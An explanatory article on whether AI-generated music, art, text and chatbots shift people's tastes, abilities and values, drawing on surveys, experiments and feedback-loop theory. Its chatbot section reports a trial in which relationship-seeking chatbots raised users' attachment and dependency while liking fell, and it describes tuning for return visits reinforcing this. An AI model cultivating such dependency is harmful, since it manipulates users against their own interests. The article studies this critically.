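# How AI-generated content affects people's tastes, abilities and values, and the feedback loops it may create

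## What does it mean for generated content to change a person?

Generated content is text, images, music or video that an AI model makes wholly or largely on its own. A few years ago it was a curiosity to most people, but by 2026 it had become an ordinary part of what many of them read, watch and hear. Much of it arrives through feeds, the ranked and nearly endless lists of items on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. Researchers in psychology, computer science and the study of culture now ask whether regular exposure to generated content changes what people like, what they can do unaided and what they care about. They also ask whether this could create a feedback loop, in which small changes in what people choose alter what algorithms supply, which then changes people again.

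Critics once said similar things about novels, radio and television. AI-generated content differs mostly in speed and cost, since a model can use a person's measured reaction to produce more content within minutes and for very little money. People arguing about the subject tend to confuse three questions: whether a change occurs, whether it lasts, and whether it is bad. A change can fade after a fortnight, and many lasting changes are welcome, such as learning to enjoy opera.

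### Taste, value and ability

Suppose 10% of the tracks a listener plays in September are AI-made, and 40% are in October. Her taste may have changed, or the only change may be in the selection of tracks offered to her.

Suppose a streaming service shows a listener 100 tracks each month, and she plays half of the AI-made tracks and half of the rest. In September, 10 of the tracks are AI-made, so she plays 5 of those and 45 others. In October, 40 are AI-made, so she plays 20 of those and 30 others. The AI share of her listening quadruples because the service shows her four times as many AI-made tracks, though she still plays half of them.

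Suppose the October menu had again included ten AI tracks, and she had played nine. Something other than the number on offer would have changed, but it still might not be her taste. The new tracks might be better than September's. The service might have moved them to the top of the list, or removed a label that used to put her off. Or she might have had a month of long drives and wanted undemanding music.

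Taste is a person's fairly stable pattern of liking and disliking among works, styles and genres. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or likes that generated content caused. A single choice is evidence of taste, but it also depends on the available options, mood and habit. To show that AI-generated music had changed a listener's taste, an experimenter would need to test the listener on the same tracks, with the same labels, before and after exposure, and again some weeks later to see whether the change had lasted. The experimenter would also need a comparison group who had not heard the AI-generated music, because tastes change anyway with age and the influence of friends.

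Suppose a feed brings Ruth slow synthetic choral music, which she has never heard before, and she plays nothing else for a month. Her taste may have changed, or she may always have been disposed to love this music. Experiments can rarely separate the two, which probably explains some of the disagreement over whether algorithms "shape" or "serve" taste.

A value is what a person holds to be good, right or important, whether or not she enjoys it, so her values and her tastes can easily differ. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports results from 9,000 people in eight countries, polled by Ipsos for the music streaming company Deezer. Of those who stream music, 61% would listen to a fully AI-made track at least once out of curiosity. Of all respondents, 69% believed that such music threatens artists' livelihoods. Groups that large must overlap, so some people would listen to music that they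 think threatens artists' livelihoods. Ruth's values would change if she stopped minding that threat, or stopped caring whether a human meant what a song expresses, though her taste could stay the same.

Ability is what a person can do or judge well without AI help. If Ruth writes songs and a music generator lets her finish a demo in an afternoon, the demo is no evidence about her ability. To test that, someone has to see what she can write without the generator, or whether she can still hear that a chorus is a weak copy of another one. People also stop doing things they can still do well. Ruth may have stopped writing verses because she was bored, and a fair test has to distinguish that from no longer being able to write them well.

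### Two kinds of optimisation

Optimised content is produced or selected to score well on a measured signal, such as ratings, clicks or watch time. A feed combines two optimisation processes, which target different people.

Developers tune a generator before the public sees its output. In a common method, called preference tuning, the model produces two answers, pictures or songs for the same request, and a rater picks the better one. From many thousands of picks, the developer fits a second model, called a reward model, which gives every output *x* a score *r(x)*. The scores are fitted so that 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) predicts the chance that a rater picks A over B. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means about a 73% chance that the rater picks it. The developer then adjusts the generator towards high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for moving too far from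 the original model. The tuned generator suits what a typical rater likes after a short time with each item. The procedure uses no information about Ruth, or about how she will feel about the song the thirtieth time she hears it.

A recommender system, the algorithm that chooses which items each user sees, starts from content that already exists. It uses Ruth's past clicks, plays, skips and viewing time to estimate how likely she is to start each item, finish it and come back for more. It combines these estimates into one score per item, ranks the items and shows her the top few. Then it records what she does and uses that record to make its next predictions. The behaviour it measures is called engagement. Unlike a rater's pick, this signal is personal and continuous, but it is an unreliable measure of quality, since people watch some videos to the end because they find them annoying.

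Chinese short dramas show how producers take part in these feedback loops. The dramas are phone serials with episodes of about a minute and a half, and AI tools can now make them from script to picture. In *AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款*, an investigation by 乐, 吕 and 陈 (2026) for the business outlet Yicai, a producer of several hits describes her formula. A visual hook comes in the first three seconds, the hero's troubles mount until second 20, the gratifying payoff runs to second 65, and an open question fills the rest. When a story works, other companies remake it with renamed leads and altered subplots. But the reporters also found that viewers who keep seeing near-identical plots click on and finish fewer of these dramas, which the platform's algorithm then ranks lower. Any formal model of such loops therefore has to allow for selection for engagement to spread a formula at first and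 penalise it later.

### Narrower, or more alike?

Writers on this subject use four words almost interchangeably, including "narrowing" and "homogenisation". Narrowing is a fall in the variety of what one person consumes or enjoys. Homogenisation means that different people's consumption or output becomes more alike. An example with four invented listeners can show that one may increase while the other decreases.

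| Listener | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | jazz, pop | jazz |
| Ben | jazz, pop | folk |
| Carla | jazz, pop | metal |
| Dev | jazz, pop | pop |

Between January and June, each of the four listeners goes from playing two genres to playing one. The group as a whole goes from two genres to four, because no two listeners share a genre in June. If we swap the column headings, each listener goes from one genre to two, while the group goes from four to two because everyone ends up with the same pair. A study that tracks only individuals can therefore find increasing variety while a culture becomes more uniform, and a study that tracks only group totals can miss that each person is hearing fewer genres.

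A person is in a filter bubble when they rarely meet other views or styles because a system leaves them out. We can't tell from the table whether Ben is in one. He is if his feed stopped suggesting jazz, but if it kept suggesting jazz and he kept skipping it, the narrowing was his own choice. An echo chamber is a setting in which a person's views are repeatedly confirmed and outside voices are absent or distrusted. Ben would be in one if he spent his evenings on a folk forum whose members agree that all AI music is worthless and treat anyone who disagrees as a paid promoter. He might see the opposite opinion there every day and discount it. Showing people more variety could therefore end a filter bubble without ending an echo chamber.

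### How much generated content people meet

Most of the striking figures on generated content measure supply. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days. Those tracks drew between 1% and 3% of streams. That share overstates human listening, because Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, made by people manipulating play counts. If 85% were also fraudulent in 2026, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. But Deezer detects AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which presumably lowers their share, so listeners on other services may hear a good deal more.

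Some evidence suggests that people have AI-made music in their playlists without knowing it. Wendel reported that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists, whereas 74% of the streaming users in the Ipsos survey thought that they had none. The new subscribers and the survey respondents are different people, although the company's headline treats them as one group that is mistaken about its own listening, and one track in a library is little exposure. Still, the gap is wide enough to make self-reported exposure look unreliable, including the reports of the 32% of respondents who say they have never listened to fully AI-made music.

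Generated text is harder to count than generated music, because no single company receives every new web page the way a streaming service receives every new track. Estimates therefore depend on running detection software on samples of pages. The number of pages is also a poor guide to what people read, and many people now get generated text straight from a chatbot. By the middle of 2026, more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI, and 76% of users had it answer questions, according to a China Internet Network Information Center study reported in *7亿用户之后* (冀, 2026).

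The most quoted figure for AI-made video comes from the China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, which published its annual report on online audiovisual media in Chengdu on 15 April 2026. AI tools produced more than two billion video and audio items in China in 2025, up more than fourteenfold in a year, according to 光明日报's *《中国网络视听发展研究报告(2026)》出炉* (2026), a newspaper summary of the report. That is about two items for each of China's 1.099 billion users of online video and audio, who spend an average of 201 minutes a day on it. How much of this content users saw depends on how often each item was played, which can't be worked out from a production count. The association also surveyed users, but accounts of the results differ. Over half regularly watch AI-made short videos, according to Xinhua's *China records over 1 billion online audiovisual users* (2026), while 洄野 (2026),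 in *生成式AI入侵，被喂食“泔水”的人开始抵抗*, a feature on the news site ifeng, wrote only that over half had come into contact with AI-made video or audio. The second claim is safer to rely on because it implies much less exposure.

Short drama has the widest gap between supply and viewing. China's broadcasting regulator counted 430,000 new micro-dramas in the first eight months of 2026, thirteen times the total for all of 2025, and over 90% of them were AI-made (白, 2026, *广电总局：前8个月上线微短剧中AI剧超九成*). In the first quarter, AI dramas made up more than 95% of launches but under 4% of plays, and live-action dramas drew 25 times as many plays, according to 新浪剧评社's *AI短剧产量占比超95%播放量却不到4%，为什么观众还是更爱真人剧？* (2026). This is an unsigned column on the portal Sina, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but 乐 and colleagues cite two monitoring firms whose data point the same way. They also report that of some 222,000 AI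 dramas that appeared in the first half of the year, 1,055, or about one in 210, passed 100 million plays. The research firm DataEye nevertheless put the audience for AI dramas at over 600 million people in the same half-year. AI dramas could have both a large audience and a small share of plays if most of those people watch only a little.

The first-quarter ratio may already be out of date. 乐 and colleagues found that all ten of the most popular titles on Hongguo, a large short-drama app, were live-action on 19 March, but only four were by 20 July. The Chinese public may have acquired a taste for AI drama, but producers were also making fewer live-action series, 1,629 in June compared with 1,934 in a month at the start of the year. Almost none of the new ones were fantasy or apocalypse stories, the genres where AI spectacle is cheapest, so a fan of those genres who wanted something new had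 little to choose from besides AI drama. As with Ruth's October, but for hundreds of millions of viewers, popularity charts cannot show how much of the shift came from taste and how much from supply.

People also encounter generated content in conversation, where there are no catalogues or play counts, so researchers have to rely on surveys. Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Daily use ranged from about 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain to almost 40% in Brazil. The advice figure seems the most relevant to values, because a person who asks what she ought to do is inviting influence, unlike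 a person skipping through songs. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers cautioned that lonely people may turn to AI, that AI companionship may affect their social lives, or that something else may explain both.

### From exposure to changed content

For exposure to generated content to start the feedback loop that worries people, the content has to change something in the person, the changed person has to behave differently, and the new behaviour has to alter what developers, producers and recommender systems supply next. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues named the wider subject in *Machine Culture* (2023), defining it as culture that machines mediate or generate. Researchers explain cultural evolution through variation, transmission and selection, and the paper argues that machines now take part in all three. Models produce new images and game strategies,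 chatbots pass on what people used to learn from one another, and recommender systems affect which items people see and copy.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. A model trained on a society's texts can be used to measure that society's culture, and when the same model is used as a chatbot, it adds to that culture. This is a theoretical reason to expect a feedback loop, in which content shapes users and users' choices shape the next content, but the paper leaves open how strong the loop is.

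The chain can break at any link. Ruth may hear hundreds of AI tracks and like them no more than before. She may come to like them but keep playing her old playlists out of habit. Or she may play them daily on Deezer, where her plays will not cause AI tracks to be recommended to anyone.

The content a person sees can also change without any change in the person. An illustrator whom 洄野 interviewed finds AI images useless for her work and has blocked them on her phone. Yet whenever she looks at one related item, the platform's algorithm starts sending her more, even though her taste hasn't changed.

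## Do people like generated content, and does seeing more of it change what they like?

People often like AI-made work at least as much as human work when nobody tells them which is which. In an experiment by Porter and Machery, 230 people read ten poems. Five were by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of other poets. Participants rated the quality of each poem from 1 to 7, then guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed the responses and found an average rating of 5.30 for the AI poems and 4.18 for the human ones. The guesses were right 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

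Porter and Machery attributed readers' preference for ChatGPT 3.5's poems to their being more straightforward. Few critics would conclude from this preference that ChatGPT 3.5 writes better than Shakespeare. Someone reading ten poems in a row for a survey will probably favour the ones they understand immediately.

The gap is about as wide for faces. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, showed 54 people a mix of real and AI-made faces, in greyscale and cropped to remove the hair, and asked how attractive each one was. The AI faces averaged 4.58 out of 7 and the real ones 3.55. That is an effect size of d = 1.31, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores, and 0.8 counts as large. The researchers had matched the faces on age, colouring and structure, but other differences remained.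 When participants later tried to tell the AI faces from the real ones, two-thirds said they had looked at surface cues such as smooth skin, so the result may mostly reflect a preference for smooth skin.

### What a label does

People usually like a work less when they learn that an AI made it. The meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) found that this penalty was small in 27 studies of emotion and valuation, which cover how much people enjoy or prize a work, and in six studies of basic perception. It was moderate in 26 studies of knowledge and meaning. An AI label therefore seems to affect what people think a picture means more than how much they enjoy it. This fits the distinction between taste and value, since a person can enjoy a song and still mind that no one meant to express anything by it.

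The penalty also varied with the viewers' age, the style of the art and the setting. These factors left so much variation unexplained that de Rooij concluded the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to art. De Rooij said in PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* (2026) that the bias looked particularly strong in online studies. Experiments in galleries and museums are meant to check this, and the first results are due in late 2026.

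Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) measured this penalty in a typical online study, *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*. They showed about two-thirds of their 470 American participants one of three pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. Half of these viewers read that an AI had made the picture, and the other half read that it was by Mika J. Baker, an invented artist. Viewers rated how beautiful and moving the picture was on a seven-point scale. The same pictures averaged 4.93 when credited to Baker and 4.32 when credited to AI, an effect size of 0.47.

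### When people guess who made it

Most pictures reach people without a trustworthy label, so viewers guess whether a person or an AI made them. The largest test of how those guesses relate to liking began in autumn 2024, when the writer Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and asked readers to pick out the human-made ones. These were 24 well-regarded works, ranging from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations. The other 26 came from people who make AI art, and Alexander had screened out any with obvious defects such as malformed hands. The test drew 11,123 participants, and the median participant got 60% right. After judging the pictures, participants named a favourite and gave their opinion of AI art on a scale from 1 to 5.

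Chen and colleagues analysed the 9,152 people who named a favourite picture and had judged who made it. AI pictures made up 52% of the set and nearly 56% of the favourites. The most popular picture, *Riverside Cafe*, was AI-made. The table shows how the choices varied with people's opinion of AI art.

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | AI-made favourite believed human | Favourite was AI-made and believed human |
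|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

Of the people who most disliked AI art, 47% picked an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those who liked it most. The difference is real but modest, and taste may not explain all of it. The most negative group was slightly better at spotting AI pictures (64% of its answers were right, against 60% in the most positive group). Its members chose a favourite after judging every picture, so they could avoid any they had identified as AI.

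A rough calculation suggests that this is mostly what happened. Participants overall judged 42% of the AI pictures and 63% of the human pictures to be human-made. Someone choosing a favourite at random from the pictures they had called human would choose an AI picture about 42% of the time. In the most negative group, 43% of the favourites that people believed to be human were AI-made, so their dislike seems to have applied almost entirely to the AI pictures they recognised. About one in ten of this group chose a favourite that they had correctly identified as AI, compared with about one in four of the most positive group.

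Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in a different pattern. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while other participants said so of the same pictures only 55% of the time. Some people call most pictures human, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone, so the researchers fitted a model that removes both tendencies:

JudgedHuman = β × Favourite + (this person's general tendency) + (this picture's general appearance) + error

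The estimate of β was 22.1 percentage points. It was positive for all 50 pictures, and nearly the same whether the favourite was AI-made (21.8 points) or human-made (22.4 points). Recognition of famous paintings can't explain the result, because the estimate was 22.6 points among participants who had never seen any of the pictures before.

This association has two obvious explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, as the label experiments suggest, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it. The association was stronger among people who disliked AI art (24.8 points) than among those who liked it most (16.6), which favours the first explanation. But it was still large among those who liked AI art most, who have less reason to mark a picture down for being AI-made. In the poetry data, readers rated each poem before guessing its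 author, and each extra point of rated quality still went with an 11.5-point higher chance of guessing "human". Both processes could well be at work, and separating them would take an experiment that changes people's enjoyment while keeping the picture the same.

The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take a test about AI, and the pictures had been selected to be difficult. The percentages would probably differ for a random sample of people looking at pictures in their feeds.

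### Why ratings and choices disagree

Some of the contradictions in this research come from how researchers measure preference. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) had 250 people rate works on a scale in one experiment and 102 people choose between two works in another. The results conflicted, with people preferring human art when they had to choose. The researchers suggest that rating scales are too insensitive to detect this preference reliably.

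Suppose a viewer likes two pictures and slightly prefers the human-made one. If she rates them on a five-point scale, she gives both a 4, and the ratings don't show her preference. Ratings are also noisy to compare between people, because one person's 4 is another person's 3. If she has to choose between the pictures instead, she picks the human-made one, but her choice counts the same as that of someone with a strong preference. If every viewer slightly prefers the human-made picture, it wins 100% of the votes, even though hardly anyone cares about the difference.

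The format can't explain everything, though. Porter and Machery's readers used a scale and clearly favoured the AI poems. In an experiment from *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026), readers had to choose between two stories and also favoured the AI ones. The selection of works probably matters at least as much as the format, and a researcher can get a different result by picking stronger human pictures or weaker AI ones.

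Jacobs and colleagues argue that comparisons are closer than ratings to how people deal with art, which seems right for someone buying a print. But a person scrolling through videos sees one at a time and decides whether to keep watching. That is more like a very fast rating, though neither format is quite like using a feed.

### Does preference tuning produce kitsch?

People often like generated work, but many also complain about "slop", mass-produced AI content that looks good and feels empty. Klinge and colleagues argue that both reactions make sense if language models systematically produce kitsch. They take their criteria for kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch shows a subject, such as children running on grass, that reliably triggers a stock emotion. Its style is competent and conventional, so everyone recognises the subject immediately. It adds nothing to what the audience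 already associated with that subject.

They connect each criterion to how developers build the models. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which rewards common continuations and makes its style competent and conventional. Broad emotions such as grief and first love presumably occur more often in that text than unusual mixtures of feeling, so the model tends towards them too. Preference tuning then pushes the model towards whatever raters like, which is roughly what mass appeal means. Finally, they argue that a model has no inner life and so has nothing of its own to communicate.

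One study used ten winning stories, each about 500 words long, from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reduced each story to a one-sentence premise and then wrote a new story from that premise without seeing the original. When 101 readers compared the pairs without knowing who had written each story, they preferred the AI story in 67% of the ratings.

Whether readers found the AI story kitschier depended on how they defined "kitsch". Each reader chose one of four definitions before starting. Readers who defined it as emotionally charged content picked the AI story as kitschier 85% of the time, and those who defined it as easy, instantly accessible writing did so 71% of the time. Both definitions have support in the academic literature. The figure was only 32% among readers who defined kitsch as bad art and 42% among those who defined it as quirky or niche taste. In a pilot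 study where readers used their own definitions, their choices split evenly overall.

Kitsch did not always put people off. Readers who defined it as easy writing enjoyed the AI story 80% of the time when they found it the kitschier of the two, compared with 52% when they found the human story kitschier.

The experiment supports the claim that GPT-4o's stories are sentimental and easy to read, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that preference tuning is the cause. One of the human stories, about a drunk man on a park bench who once lost track of his daughter in a playground, leaves a good deal unsaid. GPT-4o's premise for it begins "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair". Much of the subtlety was already lost before GPT-4o wrote its own story from that premise, and a human writer given only the premise might also have produced kitsch. The study did not include such a writer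 for comparison. It also did not compare a model before and after preference tuning, which would test the cause directly.

The argument from intention has a different problem, which is that no reader's judgement could count against it. If kitsch is by definition work without an artistic intention, and a model can't have one, then everything a model writes alone is kitsch, whatever the words are. Klinge and colleagues accept that an artist with something to say can use a model without producing kitsch. The 26 AI pictures in Alexander's test came from people who make AI art, so someone had at least chosen the prompts and discarded the failures.

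### What should familiarity do to liking?

All of these experiments measure a first impression. Three older theories make different predictions about what happens when people keep meeting the same thing.

The best-known finding is the mere exposure effect. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people came to like nonsense syllables, Chinese characters and faces more after seeing them repeatedly. The usual explanation, called fluency, is that familiar items take less effort to process and people experience that ease as liking. *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences* (Smith, 2025), a Duke University doctoral dissertation, describes a later meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues that found effect sizes from 0.22 for Chinese characters to 0.41 for simple polygons. The effect did not seem to extend to actual art, with one famous exception. The psychologist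 James Cutting found that adults preferred the French Impressionist paintings that had appeared more often in the books of a university library, while children, who had presumably seen fewer of those books, showed no such pattern.

Daniel Berlyne, another psychologist, thought that repetition does two things at once. It makes a new thing less strange, which raises liking quickly at first and then levels off. It also makes the thing more tedious, and this keeps building up. A simple formula for liking after *n* exposures is

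L(n) = a(1 − e^(−bn)) − cn

where the first term is growing comfort and the second is growing boredom. With the invented values a = 4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, liking peaks at about the fifth exposure, has dropped by a quarter at the tenth and is back where it started by the twentieth. The curve is an upside-down U. Complex works should peak later than simple ones because they take longer to become boring. Knight's model of how people and algorithms can narrow taste builds on this curve.

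The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker offered a more optimistic account in 1977. They suggested that listening to music builds up what became known as consumption capital, a stock of knowledge and skill that makes later listening more rewarding. Someone who has heard a hundred string quartets notices things in the next one that a newcomer misses. In their account, the listener's underlying taste stays the same while she gets better at enjoying quartets. An experimenter who saw only her ratings go up could not tell whether her taste or her skill had changed.

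Berlyne's theory and consumption capital can both apply to the same listener, because a person can tire of one song while learning to love its genre. This difference matters for generated content because a model can supply endless new tracks in the same style, so a listener can grow more familiar with the style without hearing any one track often enough to tire of it. 乐 and colleagues described viewers of Chinese short dramas who did tire of new series with nearly identical plots, so there must be a limit.

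### Tests of repeated exposure

Cutting had used only high-quality paintings, so his work didn't show whether people would also come to like bad ones. Researchers at the University of Leeds tested both kinds, as the university describes in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* (2013). They used landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer had called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Over 100 students took part. One group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times during their classes, while a control group did not see them in class. Exposure increased liking for Millais and reduced it for Kinkade.

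The researchers concluded that quality, as well as familiarity, affects how much people like a painting. If generated content is kitsch, people should like it less the more they see of it, which would be mildly reassuring. But the experiment compared only two painters, and Smith points out that the verdict on Kinkade rested on the artistic judgement of three of the researchers. Berlyne's theory could also explain the result without reference to quality, since Kinkade's pictures may be easier to take in at a glance and so become boring sooner.

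Smith ran the more direct test, using 42 surrealist landscapes made by DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI image generator. Each of 303 participants saw half of the pictures three times, for three seconds at a time, and then rated all 42 on a five-point scale. The pictures they had seen before averaged 3.13 and the new ones 3.11, so repetition made almost no difference to how much people liked them. In a pilot, 88 people also judged repeated pictures more likely to be the work of a human, but this effect disappeared in the larger sample.

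Smith found similar results with human-made abstract paintings. Repeating a painting three times didn't change how much people liked it, but they found repeated paintings less moving than new ones (2.96 out of 5, against 3.19). Repetition may make paintings less moving before it makes people like them less.

The null result doesn't rule out an effect of repetition. Smith also tried five repetitions of Chinese characters, one of the materials in which Zajonc first found the effect. Average ratings rose only from 3.38 to 3.44, which could easily be chance with 36 students. A method that can't clearly reproduce the effect on its classic material might miss a small effect on AI art. Liking may also have risen and fallen again within four viewings, as in Berlyne's curve. Participants rated a repeated picture on their fourth viewing and a new one on their first, so the two ratings could be equal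 even though liking had changed in between.

A single exposure seems to do little to people's broader attitudes. Malecki and colleagues also had a control group who saw no picture. Viewers of the "AI" picture were no more willing than this group to accept AI as an artist, and no more likely to see it as a threat or to think that it has a mind. Viewers who liked the picture more were also more accepting of AI as an artist (a correlation of 0.49), but this may only be because people who already approve of AI art like AI pictures more. The researchers say that a change in attitudes probably needs repeated exposure, more time or both.

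Exposure might also change what looks normal. Psychologists have long known that after people stare at stretched faces, ordinary faces look squashed. Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of effect with smoothing and sharpening filters, which are common on social media, in *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*. In their first experiment, 48 people saw celebrity faces that were strongly blurred, strongly sharpened or unaltered. They then saw pairs of photographs, each an original and a slightly filtered copy, and had to pick the original. The researchers scored each choice as −1 for a blurred copy, 0 for the original and +1 for a sharpened copy.

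People who had looked at blurred faces averaged 0.27, compared with 0.39 for those who had seen untouched faces, so blurring had begun to look a little more natural to them. Sharpened faces had no clear effect. The shift also appeared with photographs of celebrities whom participants had not seen filtered.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Later experiments in the series found it after five minutes but not after three seconds, which would be strange if the filters had changed how people remember the faces. Buerling and colleagues see no substantial evidence that they had. Earlier studies found that adaptation to stretched faces can last up to a week, so filters could conceivably have a longer-lasting effect. But participants in all of these experiments judged which face looked real, not which one they liked, and a person could get used to smooth skin without coming to prefer it.

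### Liking less and wanting more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer experiment on what happens when people talk every day to a chatbot that behaves as if it wants a relationship. Such a chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and life experiences, and shows an interest in the user as a friend might. The researchers started from a distinction in the psychology of addiction between liking, which is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that she no longer enjoys.

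They needed a way to turn the behaviour up and down smoothly, so they used a steering vector. When a language model processes text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it while the model was running:

new state = old state + λ × (relationship-seeking direction)

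At λ = 0, the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual. It was very warm at λ = +1 and cold and formal at λ = −1, and there were also versions at λ = +0.5 and λ = −0.5. A user can't easily override this setting by prompting, as she might override a written instruction. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.28.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (emotional matters or British politics) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

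After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about three points over the whole trial. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounted for more than half of the change in the gap. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the cold ones.

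Measures of wanting, by contrast, were higher with the relationship-seeking versions. In weekly ratings of how sad they felt when their conversations ended, people using these versions scored about 6 points higher on average. This sadness grew over the month in all groups, but faster with warmer chatbots. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later. People's feeling that the AI understood them declined in all groups, and faster with the warmer versions.

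When the trial ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of the group that had one conversation, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random. Overall, the warm versions did not get more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because an unusual number of people said goodbye to the coldest chatbot. Of those who said goodbye, 16% felt worse afterwards.

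Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical 2025 model was therefore already fairly close to the level with the strongest effects.

A month of using a relationship-seeking chatbot had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. But people saw the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, and were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation did not clearly change that belief.

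Averages can hide individual changes, so Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by how their liking and wanting of the AI changed over time. Both rose in 45% of participants and fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency.

Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so if the two were unrelated, chance would have put about 28% of people in the last group. The actual share was lower, meaning that liking and wanting moved together slightly more than chance would predict. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the dependency pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional matters, it was one extra person for every 11.

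The evidence on wanting is limited because most of it is self-reported feelings and intentions. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret that something is ending. Still, the random assignment makes the difference between warm and cold chatbots hard to dismiss.

The four-week study lasted long enough for the novelty to wear off, but a taste in music or fiction can take years to form. The experiments by Smith and by Malecki and colleagues each took a single sitting. Studies this short could not detect a slow change in what people like, even if the change was large.

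### When use stands in for approval

The split between liking and wanting is a problem for any system that treats use as a sign of approval, and it affects the two kinds of optimisation differently. Preference tuning mostly relies on judgements that people make after one short interaction. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a developer who tested the chatbots that way would have seen the 11-point lead for warmth and missed its decline to 4. The developer would then train the model to be warmer than people would want after a month.

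A recommender system can track people for months, but it records only what they do, not how much they like it. Suppose Ruth talks to a companion chatbot five times a week in January and rates it 70 out of 100. By March she talks to it eight times a week and would rate it 60, but nobody asks her. The company's records show a 60% increase in use. An algorithm that learns from those records will offer similar chatbots to people like Ruth, and a developer who tunes the next version for return visits will strengthen whatever brought her back.

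Kirk and colleagues could not show this, because their participants talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule. Use can also follow liking quite closely, as it did when viewers tired of formulaic short dramas. Use becomes a misleading measure of liking when wanting can grow without liking, which seems plausible for a chatbot that acts like a friend but less obvious for a landscape painting. Smith and the Leeds researchers asked people how much they liked the pictures or how moving they found them, so their results can't show whether anyone had started to want more of a picture they no longer enjoyed.

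## How could people and algorithms narrow taste together?

A system that treats use as approval will make mistakes, but these narrow taste only if they build up as the feedback loop repeats. One cycle could take years, and platforms rarely run experiments for that long, so researchers have mostly studied these loops with mathematical models and simulations. With a model, they can prove that narrowing follows from certain assumptions, but not that real listeners and platforms satisfy them.

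### Curators that stop exploring

Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, loved some songs that Spotify recommended, but it kept recommending them until he couldn't stand them. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026), his essay on a longer article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, describes a model of how this could happen to whole genres. In the model, a listener's enjoyment of a style follows the upside-down U that Berlyne proposed, rising with familiarity and then falling with boredom. A curator, either an algorithm or a person, chooses what she hears to try to maximise her engagement.

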